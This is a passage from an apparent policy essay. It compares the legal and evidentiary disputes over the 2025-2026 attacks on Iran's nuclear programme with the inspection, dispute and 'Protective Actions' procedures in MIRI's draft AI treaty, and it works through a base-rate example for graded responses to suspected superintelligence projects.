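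The Congressional Research Service thinks the lack of a ruling on Iran has made little practical difference, because the Security Council could act on the IAEA's safeguards findings instead. That is right about sanctions but less convincing about the two attacks on Iran, whose supporters relied on claims about a bomb that no international body was responsible for checking.

### Three claims about one programme

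In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. In June Donald Trump responded, "She's wrong" (Roll Call, 2026). Gabbard then said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to finish one. Her two statements are compatible, because a country can be capable of producing a weapon without having decided to do so.

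When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken new steps to weaponize its enriched uranium and had enough for nine bombs. The Israeli military said Iran had made concrete progress on bomb components. If that was true, and the components had no other use, Iran had broken Article II under the Foster criteria, whether or not Khamenei had decided to finish a bomb.

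Israel published little of its evidence. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said a few days later that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Israel could still have been right, since inspectors mostly track nuclear material and could easily miss work on explosives or detonators. But without the agency's confirmation, other governments had to take Israel's word or reject it.

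American and Israeli officials may have disagreed about the facts. But because the NPT doesn't say where manufacture begins, they could have agreed on what Iran was doing in a workshop and still disagreed about whether it was building a bomb.

On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day but cancelled because Israel attacked Iran that morning. The United States joined the attacks on 21 June, and together the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running.

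### Sanctions that no one could veto

UN sanctions returned three months later through an unusual voting rule. Normally, any permanent member of the Security Council can veto new sanctions. But under the 2015 nuclear deal, if a participant complained of "significant non-performance", the Council had to vote on continuing sanctions relief, and any permanent member could veto that. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, and the old restrictions came back on 27 September.

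For years, inspectors had recorded Iran's breaches of the deal's numerical limits, such as those on the number of centrifuges and the level of enrichment. The three governments could point to these breaches without having to show that Iran wanted a bomb. The precise limits made their accusation much easier to support than one under Article II.

Iran, Russia and China still objected that the three governments had broken the deal themselves and so had no right to complain. The United States had faced a similar objection in 2020, when it tried to restore the sanctions two years after leaving the deal. Most of the Council held that it was no longer a participant, and the UN did not act. Even if a treaty lets one member trigger a penalty, the other members may dispute whether that member was entitled to.

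### The legal case for attacking

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Time (2026) reported that Trump told congressional leaders on 4 March that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks without the attack. Two weeks after that briefing, Gabbard wrote in her testimony to the Senate that Iran had made no effort since June 2025 to rebuild its enrichment capability, and that the entrances to the bombed underground sites were sealed with cement.

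Iran still had highly enriched uranium, so Gabbard's testimony doesn't show that a bomb was impossible. But her testimony is hard to reconcile with a two-week timeline, because Iran would have had to recover the uranium, turn it into metal and build a working device around it. Gabbard also told senators that Iran "maintained intention" to rebuild its enrichment programme (Al-Monitor, 2026). Intending to enrich uranium is different from intending to build a weapon, but people who already suspected Iran could easily take her words to mean a weapon.

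The president had already ordered the attack when Senator Jon Ossoff asked Gabbard, the official responsible for the evidence, whether the intelligence agencies had judged that Iran posed an "imminent nuclear threat". She answered that only the president could determine what was a threat, according to Zeale.

Imminence matters because the UN Charter allows states to use force against each other only if the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Council authorised neither attack on Iran. In June 2025 Israel told the Council that Iran posed an existential and imminent threat, and the United States said it was acting in collective self-defence of Israel.

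Many lawyers accept that a state may defend itself against an attack that is about to happen. Defenders of the strikes start from this principle and argue that nuclear weapons change what "about to happen" means. They say a threatened state can't wait until a nuclear missile is in the air, so it may act at the last point when acting would still work. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024, so Israel hardly needed to prove that Iran was hostile.

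This argument depends on which step counts as decisive, and that has not been defined. If it is a leader's order to build a bomb, the last chance to attack had probably not arrived by June 2025. If it is making components, the last chance may have arrived by then. If it is collecting enough enriched uranium, the last chance had come much earlier, and a threatened state could have attacked at almost any time in the previous few years.

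Opponents reply that this stretches self-defence until it covers prevention. Under the classic test, set out by Daniel Webster as American secretary of state in the 1840s, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A bomb that a country has not built cannot create such a need, and even a finished bomb is not an attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The NPT also gives its members no right to bomb a state that breaks it.

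I think the opponents have the better reading of the Charter as it stands, though governments that fear a nuclear attack may not care much.

A clearer Article II would have given the Board or the Council a more definite question to vote on before anyone decided to bomb. But it would not have made the attacks lawful, because breaching a treaty is not an armed attack.

### What the attacks did to the evidence

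Before June 2025, inspectors could say how much highly enriched uranium Iran had and where it was, but afterwards they could not. Iran suspended cooperation in July, and in November it ended an inspection agreement it had signed in September. Almost all the remaining checks stopped when the second war began.

On 10 June 2026 the Board demanded a full account of Iran's nuclear material and access to verify it. It did not refer Iran to the Security Council, as Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported, and made no new finding of non-compliance. On 9 September it voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new measures there, so Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described action as unlikely. By then the dispute was mostly about access.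 Iran's ambassador said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", while Western governments cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remained.

In the three months before the IAEA Board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA had also noticed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran stores much of its enriched uranium. Iran could be moving the uranium or doing maintenance, and satellite pictures alone can't show which.

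Diplomacy has stalled too. On 18 June the two sides signed a memorandum to end the war, but they then missed an August deadline for a nuclear agreement (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). On 1 December Trump said the United States was no longer looking for one "in any way, shape, or form" (Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026). On 4 December mediation was still stalled and strikes on Gulf shipping were continuing (Al-Monitor's *Iranian president says Iran is ready for dialogue with US*, 2026).

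Iran may also leave the NPT. In March 2026, a member of its parliament introduced a bill to withdraw (Flatoff 2026, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*). After two bombing campaigns, Iran could easily claim the "extraordinary events" that the treaty requires for withdrawal. It was still a member in late September.

### The procedure in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft deals with suspicion in three articles. Article X covers inspections, Article XI covers disputes, and Article XII covers "Protective Actions," which can include military force.

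Any party may request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the Executive Council agrees, the country concerned must open the site within 24 hours, a great improvement on the 24 days the 2015 Iran deal allowed. Until the site opens, other parties may watch it and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The Council would have difficulty agreeing because the United States and China each have a veto. Either could block an inspection of its own data centre, since the three articles don't require an accused member to abstain. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. MIRI's draft would be stronger if an inspection went ahead unless both the United States and China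 objected. Each could then harass the other with weak accusations, but the limit of 20 a year would contain this.

Under Article XI, a party with a concern notifies the country it suspects. That country must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days, half the time the chemical convention allows. If the explanation isn't good enough, the accuser can go to the Council. When the Council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The vetoes apply here too, so the Council could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's agreement.

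Article XII instead lets a party act when there is "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is conducting or "imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at developing superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the party should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a facility. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party must publish what it is targeting and when it will stop.

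The Council reviews each action, but the article requires no vote beforehand, so the vetoes apply at the wrong stage. China could block an inspection of a Chinese data centre but not a US attack on it, and the United States could then block any finding that its attack was unjustified. A government refused an inspection would have more reason to consider force and less evidence on which to base that decision.

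Under the article, parties would also promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation and not to retaliate. It is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing keeping that promise after an attack on one of its own data centres. Countries outside the treaty would not have made the promise. The draft appeals to self-defence under the UN Charter, but states can't widen that right by signing a separate agreement, because the Charter prevails over other treaties.

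Scher and colleagues would answer that states will act against a mortal threat whatever a treaty contains, so it is better to write down the conditions for acting. That is a reasonable defence of having an Article XII, but a weaker defence of this version, especially since they cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. The attackers in that case never had to show their evidence to anyone who could refuse them.

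### What "credible" would have to mean

The draft doesn't define credible evidence. In a case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice set a fairly high standard for how much proof a state needs before using force. American forces destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1988 after a mine damaged a US warship. In 2003 the court found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and held that the United States had not justified its attack as self-defence.

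A suspected bid for superintelligence would be harder to prove than a mine, because the accuser has to show a project's aim as well as its actions. MIRI's draft largely avoids this difficulty by presuming the aim from an unauthorised training run, but that presumption is weak grounds for a strike.

A better standard would require at least two kinds of evidence from different sources, such as chip records and testimony from an employee. The accused developer should have had its five days to answer, unless waiting would plainly make it too late to act. And the accuser should have convinced somebody who didn't already agree with it. Intelligence services will resist that last condition because sharing evidence can expose their sources. Presenting the evidence isn't enough, though. In February 2003 the United States set out its case against Iraq to the UN Security Council, failed to persuade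 several members, and went to war the next month over weapons that did not exist.

How well the vetoes work depends on who is under suspicion. If it is a third country, evidence that persuades both the United States and China is probably good, since the two have different sources and interests. If it is one of the two, the other decides what evidence is credible. One fix would be to let the treaty's technical body publish findings of fact that no member could veto, and to keep the veto for decisions about how to respond. The draft already gives both countries all the information the technical body receives, so they would at least be arguing over the same records.

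### Deterrence without a procedure

The sabotage strategy of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang has no council, deadline or standard of proof, and critics have objected to this. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft, argued in 2025 that deterrence needs red lines both sides understand, and that the strategy's were too unclear. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold worried more about what rivals can observe. A government might miss a real bid because the important advance was in software, or attack a harmless project it had misread.

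*Superintelligence Strategy* already addresses some of this. It calls for governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to use inspections to tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, later defended the strategy against its critics. Their main concern is AI that carries out AI research by itself, a more specific target than "dominance".

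That narrows the line, but it would still be hard to tell when someone had crossed it. Even METR, with staff inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for the company's speed-up. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement from outside, probably in a hurry. Nuclear deterrence also relied on vague threats, as a defender could fairly point out, but those threats were meant to prevent a nuclear attack, which would have been unmistakable.

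### How often a good test is wrong

If real bids for superintelligence are rare, most of the projects that even an accurate test flags will be lawful. Suppose there are 40 large AI projects in the world, 2 of them real bids, and inspectors have a test that flags 90 percent of real bids and 10 percent of lawful projects.

On average, the test flags 1.8 real bids (2 × 0.9) and 3.8 lawful projects (38 × 0.1). About 32 percent of the 5.6 flags are correct. A government that bombed every flagged project would hit about two lawful projects for each real bid.

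The answer depends heavily on how common bids are. If 10 of the 40 projects were bids, the same test would be right three times in four. This is one reason governments could see the same evidence and disagree in good faith. An official who takes the AI companies' declared goals literally will start with a higher estimate of how common bids are than one who regards those goals as advertising.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. The table assumes that all the tests are equally accurate and that inspectors apply each later test only to projects that failed the previous one.

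| Tests failed | Real bids | Lawful projects | Flags that are right | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.8 | 3.8 | 32% | Questions, an inspection and a short pause |
| Two | 1.62 | 0.38 | 81% | A long shutdown and sanctions |
| Three | 1.46 | 0.04 | 97% | Seizing chips, or force if nothing else would work in time |

Suppose a short pause does 1 unit of harm to a lawful project, a long shutdown does 10 and an attack does 100. Attacking after the first test would do 380 units of harm to lawful projects on average. The graded response would do 3.8 units at each of its three stages, or 11.4 in total. These harm values are made up, but the graded response does far less harm whenever the early steps are much less harmful than the last one.

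The hardest assumption to meet is that the tests are independent. A large electricity bill, a large order of chips and a high estimate of training computation are all signs of a big project, so a lawful big project would fail all three tests. Inspectors would do better to combine the size of a training run with a different kind of evidence, such as which evaluations the developer runs on its model or what former employees report.

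Grading also has a drawback, because more tests give a real bid more chances to pass one. In the example, the average number of real bids that fail the first test and are then wrongly cleared is about one-third. Inspectors should therefore keep watching cleared projects for a while.

A decision to attack has to account for the war that might follow if the target is a nuclear power, and it has to compare force with a pause, not only with doing nothing. This applies even to someone who believes that a single successful bid would kill everyone, and who may therefore think a 32 percent chance is more than enough to justify an attack. If a pause would stop a real bid for long enough to check, an attack adds little protection at that stage, and the pause can be lifted if the inspectors turn out to be wrong. The case for force is stronger when a developer refuses both the pause and the inspection,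 because refusal is some evidence of a bid and leaves fewer ways to find out more.
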